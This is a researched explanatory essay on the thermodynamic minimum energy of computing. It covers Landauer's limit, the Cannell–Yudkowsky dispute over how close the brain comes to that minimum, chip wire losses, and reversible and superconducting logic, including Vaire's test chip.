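Heat can flip a stored bit, so an energy barrier must separate its two states. The time a bit lasts grows exponentially with the ratio of the barrier's height, E, to the temperature, according to a defence of Landauer's principle in the review Inference. The chance of an error falls roughly as exp(−E/kT). With a barrier of 40 kT, the chance is about 4 in 10^18, so a processor with a billion switches, each working a billion times a second, would make about four errors every second. At 60 kT, it would make one every three or four years.

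Everyone in the dispute accepts these numbers, but they disagree about whether the machine has to turn the barrier's energy into heat each time it erases a bit. If it does, the Landauer limit has little practical meaning, because the real minimum is more than 50 times higher.

Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing, has put the energy needed at about one electronvolt, or 40 kT, for any reliable irreversible device at room temperature. The LessWrong forum thread *time and energy costs to erase a bit* quotes him in support of this higher minimum. Jacob Cannell, who wrote the forum post *Brain Efficiency* on the limits of brains and computers, argues in the thread that kT ln 2 is only an average over many attempts, and that reliably moving one particular bit out of its well takes energy equal to the well's full height. In his view, any device that lowers the barrier is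 itself a bit that something else must reset, using the same amount of energy.

The argument about averages fails when the change is slow. Suppose the barrier is already low, so the particle hops freely between the two states, and the machine then raises the energy of state 1 from zero to E. If it does this suddenly, the particle is in state 1 half the time and gets lifted with it. With E at 40 kT, the average work is 20 kT, all of which becomes heat when the particle drops into state 0.

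If the machine raises the energy slowly, the particle nearly always leaves before the state gets very high. When the gap is E′, the chance of finding it in state 1 is 1/(1 + exp(E′/kT)). Only a particle that is still there costs anything to lift, so the average work is this chance added up over every value of E′ from zero to E:

W = kT [ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−E/kT))]

At a gap of 10 kT, about one particle in 22,000 is still in state 1. At 40 kT the error rate is 4 in 10^18, but the average work is still kT ln 2 to within a few parts in 10^18. Each erasure is reliable, although the work it takes varies from one attempt to the next. More reliable erasure takes longer, because the chance of finding the particle in the wrong state shrinks exponentially as it settles. An error rate of one in 10^15 takes about 35 times the settling time.

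Raising the barrier again does almost no work on the particle, which is then at the bottom of a well. The barrier also rises and falls the same way whatever the bit was, so it creates no new record that the machine would have to erase.

An electronic device changes its barrier by charging an electrode. Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin, who worked with the American semiconductor industry, made the stronger objection that charging and discharging this electrode must itself lose at least kT ln 2 of energy, even when done slowly. Their conclusion encouraged the industry to look for ways to represent bits without electric charge.

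Connecting a capacitor C suddenly to a voltage V turns ½CV² into heat in the wire, whatever the wire's resistance. If the voltage rises gradually, the capacitor keeps up with it, so the voltage across the wire stays small and little energy becomes heat. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Boechler, Whitney and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Fundamental limits of energy dissipation in charge-based computing* by driving a 43.7-picofarad capacitor through a 10,000-ohm resistor and measuring the voltage across each. About 100 times kT ln 2 went into the capacitor in every cycle, but at frequencies below 900 cycles per second the resistor lost less than kT ln 2. The loss kept falling in proportion to the frequency until amplifier noise hid it at about half a zeptojoule.

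The experiment refutes the claim that moving charge always costs kT ln 2. But it did not erase a bit, and its energy measurement left out the energy used by the generator that supplied the smooth voltage. In their *Response to “Comment on ‘Fundamental limits of energy dissipation in charge-based computing’”* (2011), Boechler and colleagues call the generator a separate matter and say that resonant circuits could recycle its energy. A similar disagreement followed the report of a micromechanical logic gate that supposedly ran on less than kT. *Comments on “Sub-kBT Micro-Electromechanical Irreversible Logic Gate”* (2016) objects that the report left out the energy for charging the input electrode, and puts the minimum at 70 to 100 kT for both the gate and the CMOS transistors in present chips. This figure assumes that all of the charging energy turns into heat in each cycle, as it does when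 the voltage changes abruptly.

Frank joined the LessWrong thread and narrowed his claim, saying he had meant conventional designs, which erase a bit by throwing away all of its signal energy. He agreed that more elaborate procedures can in theory come closer to kT ln 2, though they usually take longer, but warned that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the control mechanism.

Conventional machines also release more than the minimum heat because their control signals are symmetric in time. A clock pulse that rises and falls symmetrically is the same when run backwards, and the laws of motion also work in both directions. A pulse that turns a 1 into a 0 could therefore equally turn a 0 into a 1, unless the first change releases enough heat to make the reverse unlikely. Releasing an amount Q makes the reverse less likely by a factor of exp(Q/kT). To keep such errors down to one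 in 10^15, every bit that flips must release about 35 kT. Half of random bits are already 0, so the average is about 17 kT per bit.

*Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* (2019) derives this logarithmic link between heat and error rate for all time-symmetric control. Adding redundant parts to correct errors makes the trade-off worse, because every part releases heat. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) describes how to avoid the trade-off by lowering the barrier before tilting the wells and raising it again before removing the tilt. This procedure is not the same when reversed in time, and it can erase a bit reliably with less heat than any symmetric one.

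The table gives the minimum average heat for each kind of erasure. The first three rows assume one error in 10^15, and the last two are the figures that Frank and the 2016 comment propose.

| How the machine erases the bit | Heat in kT | Heat in zeptojoules at 310 K |
|---|---|---|
| Two wells, slow, with the barrier raised before the tilt ends | 0.7 | 3 |
| Two wells, with a time-symmetric control signal | 17 | 74 |
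| DRAM cell holding many electrons, slow | 32 | 135 |
| Any device that discards the whole signal energy | 40 | 170 |
| CMOS logic with abrupt switching | 70–100 | 300–430 |

The 40 kT minimum is therefore a good rule for machines that switch abruptly and discard their signals, as nearly all present computers do, but it is not a law of physics. Real chips dissipate far more heat than even the highest value in the table. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best are still orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit.

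Getting below 40 kT would require switching more slowly and using control circuits that recover most of their energy. None of the experiments described here erased bits at the error rates a computer needs while also counting the energy used by the controls. Running on a brain's 20 watts at body temperature, a brain-like machine could erase 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second at the Landauer limit, but only 1.2 × 10^20 at 40 kT.

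## How close the brain is to the thermodynamic minimum

The brain runs about 10^14 synaptic events a second on 20 watts. At the Landauer limit, that power would be enough for 67 million bit erasures per event. If an event needs only a few erasures, a machine working near the limit could run a million times faster than the brain on the same 20 watts. If the brain already works within a factor of ten of the least energy possible, even the best machine would draw 2 megawatts at that speed and give all of it off as heat.

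Yudkowsky's and Cannell's estimates of how close the brain is to the thermodynamic minimum differ by about five orders of magnitude. Both know roughly how many ions a neuron pumps, but they disagree about what the pumping achieves and how much energy any other machine would need to achieve the same thing.

### Yudkowsky's estimate

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell's attack on Yudkowsky's views, quotes the passage that gives Yudkowsky's later figure of half a million times the limit. Yudkowsky attributed this inefficiency to the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump through each stretch of axon and dendrite before it can fire again. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may waste almost no energy.

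If the brain's 20 watts are divided among 1.3 × 10^16 events a second, each event uses half a million times the thermodynamic minimum. That many events would require each of 100 trillion synapses to receive 130 spikes a second, over a hundred times the rate that the brain's energy supply allows. At 10^14 events a second, each event uses 67 million times the minimum.

Much of the brain's 20 watts goes to resting potentials and upkeep, so it is fairer to count only the energy used for signalling. Lennie's estimate of 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, divided among the roughly 8,750 synapses that respond, gives about 270,000 molecules per synaptic event. An ATP molecule yields about 83 zeptojoules in a living cell, so each event uses about 23 million zeptojoules, nearly eight million times the Landauer limit.

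Counting ions gives a similar answer. At three sodium ions per ATP, pumping each ion takes 28 zeptojoules, or nine times the limit. Pumping about 54,000 ions would therefore account for Yudkowsky's figure of half a million times the limit. The currents in the receiving cell alone involve roughly 430,000 ions per event, and pumping those takes four million times the limit.

His ratio is therefore too low, if anything, provided that a synaptic event does the work of one bit operation. Even if each event needed one electronvolt (160 zeptojoules, or 37 kT at body temperature), which is about what a conventional machine uses for a reliable bit, the brain's 20 watts would still be more than a million times the power required.

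### Cannell's estimate

Cannell accepts that neurons move this many ions but denies that this is wasteful. *Brain Efficiency* derives a minimum energy requirement for the brain from the energy needed per bit, the length of its wiring and the precision of its synapses.

He puts the energy per bit at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, depending on how reliable the bit has to be. At body temperature, a 0.1-electronvolt bit fails about once in 40 times, and a 1-electronvolt bit about six times in 10^17. This energy range applies to machines that discard the energy of their signals.

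He models a wire as a row of tiles, each as long as the quantum wavelength of an electron, which is about one nanometre at one electronvolt. A passing bit uses one bit's energy in every tile, or 160 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is a million zeptojoules), which he rounds to 100. Less reliable bits, which need less energy, use about 10. Metal wires in real chips lose roughly this much, and he counts the match as strong evidence for the model.

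His total implies about 10^18 nanometres of axon and dendrite in the brain, or a million kilometres. He assumes that they carry 10 bits a second on average:

10^18 nm × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules per bit per nm = 1 watt

With the cheaper bits, the answer is 0.1 watts.

These inputs are reasonable. At Lennie's figure of ten centimetres of local axon per neuron, 19 billion cortical neurons have 1.9 million kilometres of it. A neuron that fires once a second, with each spike timed to the nearest millisecond, can convey at most about 11 bits a second. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, the maximum is about 2 bits a second. With these numbers and one electronvolt per nanometre, Cannell's formula gives 0.7 to 3.5 watts, so the result depends mainly on whether the energy per nanometre is right.

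He then assumes that a synaptic event does about the same work as one multiplication, of the incoming signal by the synapse's stored strength. An analog device, which represents a number by an amount of something instead of by digits, can do this by letting N charged particles cross a barrier. At the brain's 70 millivolts, heat sends about 6% of them the wrong way, so the count is noisy. The precision in bits is the logarithm of N minus the entropy of that noise:

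bits = log2 N − ½ log2 (2πe × p(1 − p) × N)

where p is the 6% error rate and e is 2.718. With this p, the factor in front of N happens to be almost exactly 1, and the formula shrinks to

bits = ½ log2 N

Eight bits therefore require 2^16, or about 65,000, carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, they use 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 femtojoules, so 10^14 such events a second would need 0.16 watts. Cannell gives a range of 0.1 to 1 watt because he is unsure how many events there are. His carrier count also agrees with the estimates he cites for the number of ions that cross the receiving membrane, and it is within a factor of about four of the 430,000 derived above.

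Wires and synapses together come to between 0.2 and 2 watts, against the 10 watts he assigns to the brain. He concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size. A machine with shorter wires could do better by a few orders of magnitude at most. On this view, heat rises almost in proportion to speed. By his figures, a brain-like machine that draws 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would draw 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion.

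He also compares the brain with graphics processors. The chips of 2021 moved a few hundred electrons per transistor, so he estimates that they were one to two orders of magnitude from the limit for machines of their type. They matched his estimate of the brain's throughput but used about 300 watts, thirty times his figure for the brain, so by this comparison the brain wastes little energy. This argument is weaker than the one from wires and synapses because it relies on a very uncertain conversion between synaptic events and arithmetic operations.

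### How much one synaptic event computes

In the comments on Cannell's work, Yudkowsky asked how the brain could be anywhere near the limit when each spike that reaches a synapse releases some 10,000 transmitter molecules and then drives thousands of ions through a membrane, with every step irreversible. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on a bit, because it also stores a strength, multiplies its input by that strength, adds the result to a running total, and adjusts the strength as it learns. He agreed that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it worked only as an AND gate.

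Other critics pointed out that physics does not require the multiplication to be analog. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and then erasing both inputs takes 16 erasures, or about 0.3 electronvolts. This estimate leaves out the bits lost inside the multiplier. A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 one-bit adders, each of which discards about 1.2 bits if its inputs are random, so the total is nearer 140 erasures. That still uses under 3 electronvolts, thousands of times less than Cannell's 10,000.

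Cannell answers that nobody can build the multiplier from bit erasures alone. It takes about 2,000 transistors, and he estimates roughly ten tiles of wire for each. At one electronvolt per transistor and per tile, a multiplication uses some 20,000 electronvolts, about twice as much as the analog version. The critics' figure is the minimum the laws of physics allow, while his is what a dense machine of ordinary switches and wires would use.

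His figure of 8 bits matters as much as the energy per bit. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of carriers a synapse needs, so a 5-bit synapse would need only about 1,000, 64 times fewer than an 8-bit one. The evidence he cites is consistent with 5 bits. Artificial neural networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well, and measurements in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, give an average of about 5 per synapse. But he points out that the most precise synapses account for most of the average energy use. If one synapse in ten had 8-bit precision and the rest had 5, the average would fall by a factor of only nine.

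Unreliable synapses are a bigger problem for the argument. A device that randomly fails to respond to half of its inputs, as Lennie assumes synapses do, cannot multiply to 8-bit precision on a single event, however many ions it moves when it responds. It would have to average over tens of thousands of events to reach that precision. The 430,000 ions probably serve mainly to change the voltage of a large, leaky cell, which a machine with smaller parts might do with far fewer.

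Another objection is that the energy estimate for 10^14 multiplications a second applies only to a machine that copies the brain's way of working, synapse by synapse. It sets no lower limit on the energy of thinking in general, because some other method might reach the same conclusions in fewer operations. This objection is much weaker for an emulation, which has to follow the brain's own method.

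### Does a wire lose energy for every nanometre?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist, disputes the wire argument in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He points out that there is no minimum energy needed to move information. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the Sun every year using practically no energy.

Ordinary chip wires do lose energy, but for a reason unrelated to tiles. A wire lies close to other conductors, so it has capacitance. To send a bit, a transistor connects the wire either to a supply at about half a volt or to ground, and charge flows in or out until the whole wire is at that voltage. The loss is proportional to the capacitance, which grows with length, and to the square of the voltage. Byrnes uses a capacitance of about 0.09 picofarads per millimetre and assumes that half of all bits differ from the one before,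 which gives a loss of 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

This is almost the same as Cannell's lower figure, so the match with real chips cannot show which of them is right. Their accounts differ once the voltage changes. Byrnes's implies that a hundredth of the voltage would reduce the loss to a ten-thousandth, while Cannell's implies a loss of at least a tenth of an electronvolt per nanometre however the hardware is engineered.

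Present chips use half a volt because transistors need it. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and the barrier has to move by about 20 kT per electron or too many electrons leak over it. The wires could work at a much lower voltage. Thermal noise on a chip wire is about 0.035 millivolts at a few billion signals a second, so a signal of 0.7 millivolts would be 20 times the noise. Half a volt is about 700 times higher than that, and energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, so the loss is about half a million times greater than the wire requires.

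That may be too optimistic for short wires. If a receiver reads the voltage at a single instant, without averaging, the reading jitters by √(kT/C), which is about 0.2 millivolts on a millimetre of wire. To keep errors to one in 10^15, the two voltage levels have to be about 16 times that far apart. Charging the wire then takes about 125 kT, or 3 electronvolts, whatever the wire's length, because a longer wire has more capacitance but less jitter. Cannell's reliable tiles would use 3 electronvolts for a wire three nanometres long and a million for a wire one millimetre long. His figure is about right for the shortest connections and far too high for long ones.

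Cannell took the tiles from work by Cavin and Zhirnov on the densest possible processor. In their design, the output of each switch has to reach about four others through wires no longer than the switches themselves, and enough electrons must be spread along those wires for every receiver to detect one. Wires and switches then use about the same energy per unit of area. Several specialists objected that this result does not apply to longer wires, in which a signal does not pass from electron to electron. Byrnes gives the example of a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring parts of the wire therefore never hold different bits, and there are no bits to erase along the way.

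A commenter who works in nanoelectronics tested the rule on a thick coaxial cable, 100 metres long, that loses about 92% of a signal at five billion cycles a second. With one watt going in, a perfect receiver limited only by thermal noise could extract about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, over 150 times less than Cannell's lower figure. At very low power, sending a bit the full 100 metres could in theory lose as little as 11 times the Landauer limit.

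Cannell replied that working cables use 1 to 5 femtojoules per millimetre and are thousands of times too thick to wire a chip. Both statements are true, but they concern engineering. He also said he regretted calling his figure fundamental, and that he meant a trade-off between size and energy that constrains machines with the densest possible wiring.

The brain's axons show a similar trade-off. Lennie's energy budget, as later corrected for sodium entry, implies that a bare cortical axon uses about 1.3 electronvolts per nanometre on each spike. If each spike conveys the maximum of about 14 bits in its timing, that is about 0.1 electronvolts per bit per nanometre, which matches Cannell's lower figure. Axons wrapped in myelin are thicker and use far less, around 0.03 electronvolts per nanometre by his own estimate.

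Loss per nanometre is therefore a property of resistive wires driven at the voltage their switches need. Removing it requires either switches that respond to about a millivolt or a tiny converter at every transistor to step the voltage up. Byrnes describes several candidates, including a mechanical switch whose lever carries hundreds of electron charges, so that a small voltage gives it as much energy as a large voltage gives a single electron. Others are quantum tunnelling transistors and pairs of piezoelectric blocks in which a small voltage squeezes one block and the other produces a larger voltage. Researchers have demonstrated some of these in laboratories, but Byrnes does not expect chipmakers to adopt them soon.

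Light and superconducting wires avoid the problem, but both have drawbacks. Light has a wavelength about a thousand times that of Cannell's electrons, so optical components are bulky. A Berkeley study describes a path to optical links that use one femtojoule per bit, or about 6,000 electronvolts. By Cannell's figures, these links would use less energy than wires only over distances longer than 6 to 60 micrometres. Some superconductors work in liquid nitrogen, but a machine built from them would have to stay at about 77 kelvin.

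In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another forum member, offered a $250 prize for checking Cannell's calculations. The prize money grew, and in July four people received $150 each, among them Byrnes, the commenter with the cable, and the person who wrote *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. Gietelink Oldenziel judged the entries on how far they advanced the debate, not on who was right. He was initially sympathetic to Cannell but came to think that the tile model was probably invalid.

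### The limits of Cannell's claim

Cannell says his limit applies only to conventional irreversible computers, which are the kind people know how to build and, he thinks, the kind the brain is. He expects reversible machines to beat it eventually. Critics replied that the phrase "the brain is near thermodynamic limits" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a law of physics. He agreed that he should always write "limits for conventional computation".

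*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* rejects reversible computing as a defence of Yudkowsky's claim. It argues that he cannot have had reversible computers in mind, because he blamed the pumping of ions, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with an exotic machine. Whatever he intended, his ratio is calculated from the Landauer limit and holds whichever kind of machine is compared with the brain. But the ratio does not show that a machine that efficient can be built, and nobody can get a millionfold improvement merely by refining conventional circuits.

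### What physicists told Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, interviewed specialists in early 2020 about whether the Landauer limit could cap how much computing a brain does. Its researcher Joseph Carlsmith had divided the brain's 20 watts by kT ln 2 and got about 10^22 bit erasures a second.

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought this was a fair first rough ceiling, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). He warned that a rigorous version would require a large research project. The Landauer limit applies to drops in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas a brain constantly takes in new information and its total entropy hardly changes. Its bits are also correlated over long distances, and its parts exchange heat with more than one reservoir.

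Wolpert expected the true number of erasures to be far below the ceiling, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send a single bit down an axon. He and his co-authors had found that ribosomes, which build proteins, are only about 100 times less efficient than the limit. He said neurons were probably much worse, though he did not know. He also thought the brain's high energy use was a reason to presume that evolution had made it efficient. Both views can be true, since evolution could only save energy using the membranes, ions and proteins it had.

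He put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude above the limit, while Cannell puts graphics chips one or two above theirs. The two comparisons use different limits. Moving 300 electrons through one volt takes 300 electronvolts, already about 16,000 times the Landauer limit for a single transistor, and one arithmetic operation uses thousands of transistors and a lot of wire.

Michael Frank, then at Sandia National Laboratories, also considered the ceiling reasonable. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, he describes most signalling in biology as highly dissipative, including transmitter release, the spike, and ion flow through channels. Engineers can save energy by using a signal's inertia to carry it along a wire, but neurons rely on diffusion, which has no inertia to use. He saw no evidence that biology attempts anything like reversible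 computing.

He allowed that chemical reactions that stay close to equilibrium, or the slow changes by which synapses learn, might do something useful while releasing less than kT per step. A count of erasures would not include them, but he guessed that any such effects are small. Neither man endorsed a figure for the brain's distance from the minimum, but their remarks about neurons fit Yudkowsky's comparison much better than Cannell's.

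### Three ways to set the minimum

The table compares the minimum energies in the dispute with what neurons use for signalling, assuming 10^14 synaptic events a second. The speed-up is how much faster than a brain a 20-watt machine could run if it used only the energy in that row.

| What the machine pays for | Energy per event | Power at brain speed | Speed-up on 20 watts | Who uses the comparison |
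|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare erasure of one bit | 3 zJ | 0.3 microwatts | 67 million | Yudkowsky; Wolpert and Frank, as a ceiling on erasures |
| Bare erasure of two 8-bit inputs | 48 zJ | 5 microwatts | 4 million | Cannell's critics |
| Conventional wiring and analog synapses | 2–20 million zJ | 0.2–2 watts | 10–100 | Cannell |
| Ion pumping for signals, as in neurons | 23 million zJ | 2.3 watts | 9 | Both sides, as the brain's actual cost |

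The gap between the second and third rows is wide, and machines in between are possible in principle. Suppose engineers solved the voltage problem, so that wires used almost no energy, but kept Cannell's noisy analog synapses at 0.1 electronvolts per carrier. If every synapse needed only 5 bits, the synapses would use 1.6 milliwatts at brain speed, so 20 watts could run them about 12,000 times faster. If one synapse in ten needed 8 bits, the speed-up would be about 1,700.

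## Reversible computing: avoiding the cost of erasure

Every minimum in that table applies to a machine that discards information, signal energy or both. A reversible computer has gates that keep enough information to avoid the Landauer limit, and circuits that return most of their signal energy to the power supply. Physicists know of no lower bound on the heat that such a machine gives off per operation if it can run arbitrarily slowly.

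### Gates that can run backwards

An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs, 00, 01 and 10, all produce a 0. Addition also loses information, since a total of 4 could have come from 2 + 2 or 1 + 3 (Quanta Magazine, *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, 2025). A Toffoli gate avoids this loss by having three outputs as well as three inputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1.

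| First two inputs | AND gate | Toffoli gate, third input 0 | Toffoli gate, third input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 0 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 1 | 111 | 110 |

The eight possible outputs of the Toffoli gate are all different, so each one identifies its inputs, and running the gate again restores them. When the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. When the third input is 1, the third output is their NAND, the opposite of AND, from which engineers can build any logic circuit. A reversible machine can therefore compute anything an ordinary one can, but it needs a fresh 0 or 1 for every gate and ends up holding bits it no longer needs.

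### Bennett's method

Landauer expected these leftover bits to fill the memory and regarded reversible computing as a dead end. In 1973 Bennett, his colleague at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing anything. The machine runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which loses no information because the copying can be reversed. Finally it runs the calculation backwards, removing each intermediate result by undoing the step that produced it, until only the input and the answer remain.

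The method roughly doubles the number of steps, and until the backward run begins it needs memory for every intermediate result. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use much less memory in exchange for more steps. (Quanta Magazine describes this trade the other way round.)

Suppose a calculation passes through four states, each computed from the one before. With room to save all four, the machine computes states 1 to 4 and then undoes 3, 2 and 1, which takes seven steps. With room for only three, it computes 1 and 2, undoes 1, computes 3 and 4, and undoes 3. It then has to compute state 1 again so that it can undo state 2, and finally it undoes state 1. This takes nine steps.

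Each extra saved state doubles the length of calculation the machine can finish cleanly but nearly triples the number of steps. With Bennett's scheme, a calculation of 1,024 steps needs room for only 11 saved states but takes 59,049 steps, 58 times the original number. A machine with room for all 1,024 states would take 2,047 steps.

Reversible steps release some heat at any finite speed, so the extra steps add heat. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) assign an amount of energy to each reversible step and each erasure, then work out which mixture uses the least. If erasing a saved state uses less energy than a reversible step, the machine should erase everything as soon as it has finished with it. If erasure uses more, the best plan for a long calculation is to run a block of steps reversibly, erase one saved state, and repeat.

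With room for four saved states and an erasure that uses as much energy as eight reversible steps, the best block is four steps long. It takes nine reversible steps and one erasure, which together use the energy of 17 reversible steps, or 4.25 per step of progress. Erasing every state immediately would use 9 per step of progress. The proof covers calculations that move from one complete state to the next. A calculation whose parts can advance separately might use less energy.

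### Adiabatic switching

Keeping the information saves energy only if the circuit also recovers its signal energy. These requirements are separate, but in electronics they depend on each other.

When a capacitor C charges to a voltage V over a time t, the average current is CV/t. A current flowing through a resistance R turns R times its square into heat each second, so over the whole time t the loss is

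loss = (RC/t) × CV²

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the capacitor takes to respond to a sudden change. For a small transistor and a short wire, RC might be about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Charging the capacitor over a nanosecond would then lose a thousandth of CV², which is 500 times less than the ½CV² lost in an abrupt change.

Running the circuit at half speed doubles t, which halves the energy lost per operation. The circuit also does half as many operations each second, so its power falls to a quarter. An ordinary circuit at half speed still loses the same energy per operation, so its power falls only to half.

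To get the energy back, the circuit has to connect the capacitor to a supply that starts at the capacitor's voltage and then ramps down slowly. It can do this only if some other part of the circuit still holds enough information to determine whether the bit is 0 or 1. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, uses this to answer engineers who dismiss reversible logic because ordinary switching uses about a million times the Landauer limit. He argues that an adiabatic circuit that erases a bit dissipates the whole signal energy, not just kT ln 2. Reversible logic therefore becomes useful at switching energies about a million times higher than the Landauer limit alone would suggest.

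### Leakage, thresholds and the power supply

A real circuit has two further losses, so the total for each operation is

loss = (RC/t) × CV² + E + P × t

E is a fixed loss that arises mainly because a transistor does not conduct until its control voltage passes a threshold, so a small voltage difference remains and then collapses abruptly. P is the power that leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. A slower circuit leaks for longer during each operation, so there is a best speed, at which the leakage and charging losses are equal, and running below it wastes more energy per operation. Cutting the leakage power to a quarter halves the best speed and halves the sum of these two losses at that speed.

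Adiabatic circuits also usually carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Their power supply charges and discharges the nodes in every cycle, while an ordinary node uses switching energy only when its value changes. If an ordinary node charges in one cycle out of ten, the adiabatic version has to recover 90% of its energy to use as little as the ordinary one.

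The power supply causes the most trouble, because it has to deliver smoothly ramped voltages and take the charge back. This usually requires a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings between the chip's capacitance and a coil. A resonator loses about 2π/Q of its energy in each cycle, where Q is its quality factor. At a Q of 60 it loses about a tenth, however gradually the logic switches.

About a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic test chips from ordinary transistors, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026). Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip large enough to sell. DeBenedictis attributes this to the coils, a problem that engineers had identified by 1993. He proposes making the coils from superconductors that store energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field, which would let them be small and sit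 close together.

His case rests on calculations, not on a device. He calculates that one superconducting layer could handle about 2.7 watts per square centimetre at a billion cycles a second. That is enough for a chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 kelvin and gives off at most 165 milliwatts, but a leading AI processor would need hundreds of layers.

### Vaire's test chip

The best-publicised recent attempt comes from Vaire, a British company founded in 2021. Its chief technology officer is Hannah Earley, who worked out speed limits for reversible computers at Cambridge, and Michael Frank now works there too. Its first chip, Ice River, combines a resonator with simple reversible logic. Clarke reports in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the chip uses a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind the latest, and that Earley's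 team left the logic unoptimised to concentrate on the resonator.

Press reports put the saving at either 50% or 30%. The 50% figure comes from a computer simulation of the resonator. *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025) reported it in May 2025, before anyone had evaluated the physical chip. The 30% figure comes from a test in August 2025, which TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports, citing Science News.

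Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor, the energy that the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. The share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/factor, so a factor of 1 means that the circuit recovers nothing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade paper EE Times, gives measured factors of 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. These are savings of 44% and 29%, compared with 50% for the simulated factor of 2. The chip's resonator therefore came fairly close to its simulation with the capacitors, but saved less when it drove the adder.

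All of these numbers come from Vaire. Its white paper explains the recovery factor but gives no measurements, and none of the press reports includes a test by an outside laboratory. Quantum Zeitgeist dates the results to March 2025, but by Kahn's account the chip had not yet come back from the factory then, so that date is probably wrong.

According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the engineers compared the resonator with a conventional square-wave supply driving the same structures. TechRadar overstates this as a comparison with a standard processor doing the same task. An adder designed for ordinary logic would have fewer parts to charge. Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that beating a standard circuit on the same computation would be a significant step forward. Clarke reports that Vaire wants its second chip to be competitive in power, speed and area.

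Better design software might help. Thornton's program converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible adiabatic one and tries to minimise the charge that moves. He tested its optional improvement passes on 19 circuits that he had not used to develop it. They reduced the energy of 15, and the median reduction from the program's default result was 9%. These energies are modelled and leave out the power supply.

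### Superconducting logic

Reversible circuits have done much better at low temperatures. An adiabatic quantum flux parametron is a small superconducting loop containing Josephson junctions, thin barriers that a superconducting current can cross. The direction of the current in the loop stores the bit. A slowly rising control current turns the circuit's single energy well into two, and a weak input current determines which one it settles into, so the circuit never falls abruptly from one state to another.

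An ordinary Josephson junction uses about 200 zeptojoules when it switches, according to *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017). *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018) cites a measurement of 10 zeptojoules per switch, or 180 kT at the working temperature of 4 kelvin, for a flux parametron running at five billion cycles a second. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) cites a later microprocessor, MANA, whose junction devices use 1.4 zeptojoules per operation, or about 24 kT. In the numerical studies in *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa, 2019), basic gates used less than kT per switch.

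*Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports energy dissipation below kT ln 2 in hardware. This is consistent with Landauer's limit because a shift register moves bits along a row of cells without erasing them.

Cooling offsets part of the saving. Real refrigerators need several hundred watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 kelvin. At 500 watts, MANA's 1.4 zeptojoules per junction become 700 with cooling included. Thornton's figure for ordinary chips, a million times the Landauer limit, is about 3 million zeptojoules. Even if a gate needs ten junctions, the superconducting version uses several hundred times less energy, and it runs at a faster clock speed than Vaire's chip.

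The main drawback is size. The superconducting process DeBenedictis uses as his example has wires at least 0.8 micrometres wide, with gaps of a micrometre between them. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses had one cell measuring 10 micrometres on a side, the cells would cover 10,000 square metres.

Some designers want to use the circuit's momentum instead of moving it as gently as possible. In *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) simulated two coupled flux parametrons that together hold two bits in four energy wells. Their gate replaces the first bit with the NAND of both bits and leaves the second alone. When the second bit is 1, the gate only flips the first, by letting the two states swing past each other. When the second bit is 0, the gate has to erase the first. Because half of the inputs lose one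 bit, the least possible heat is on average half of kT ln 2, or 0.35 kT.

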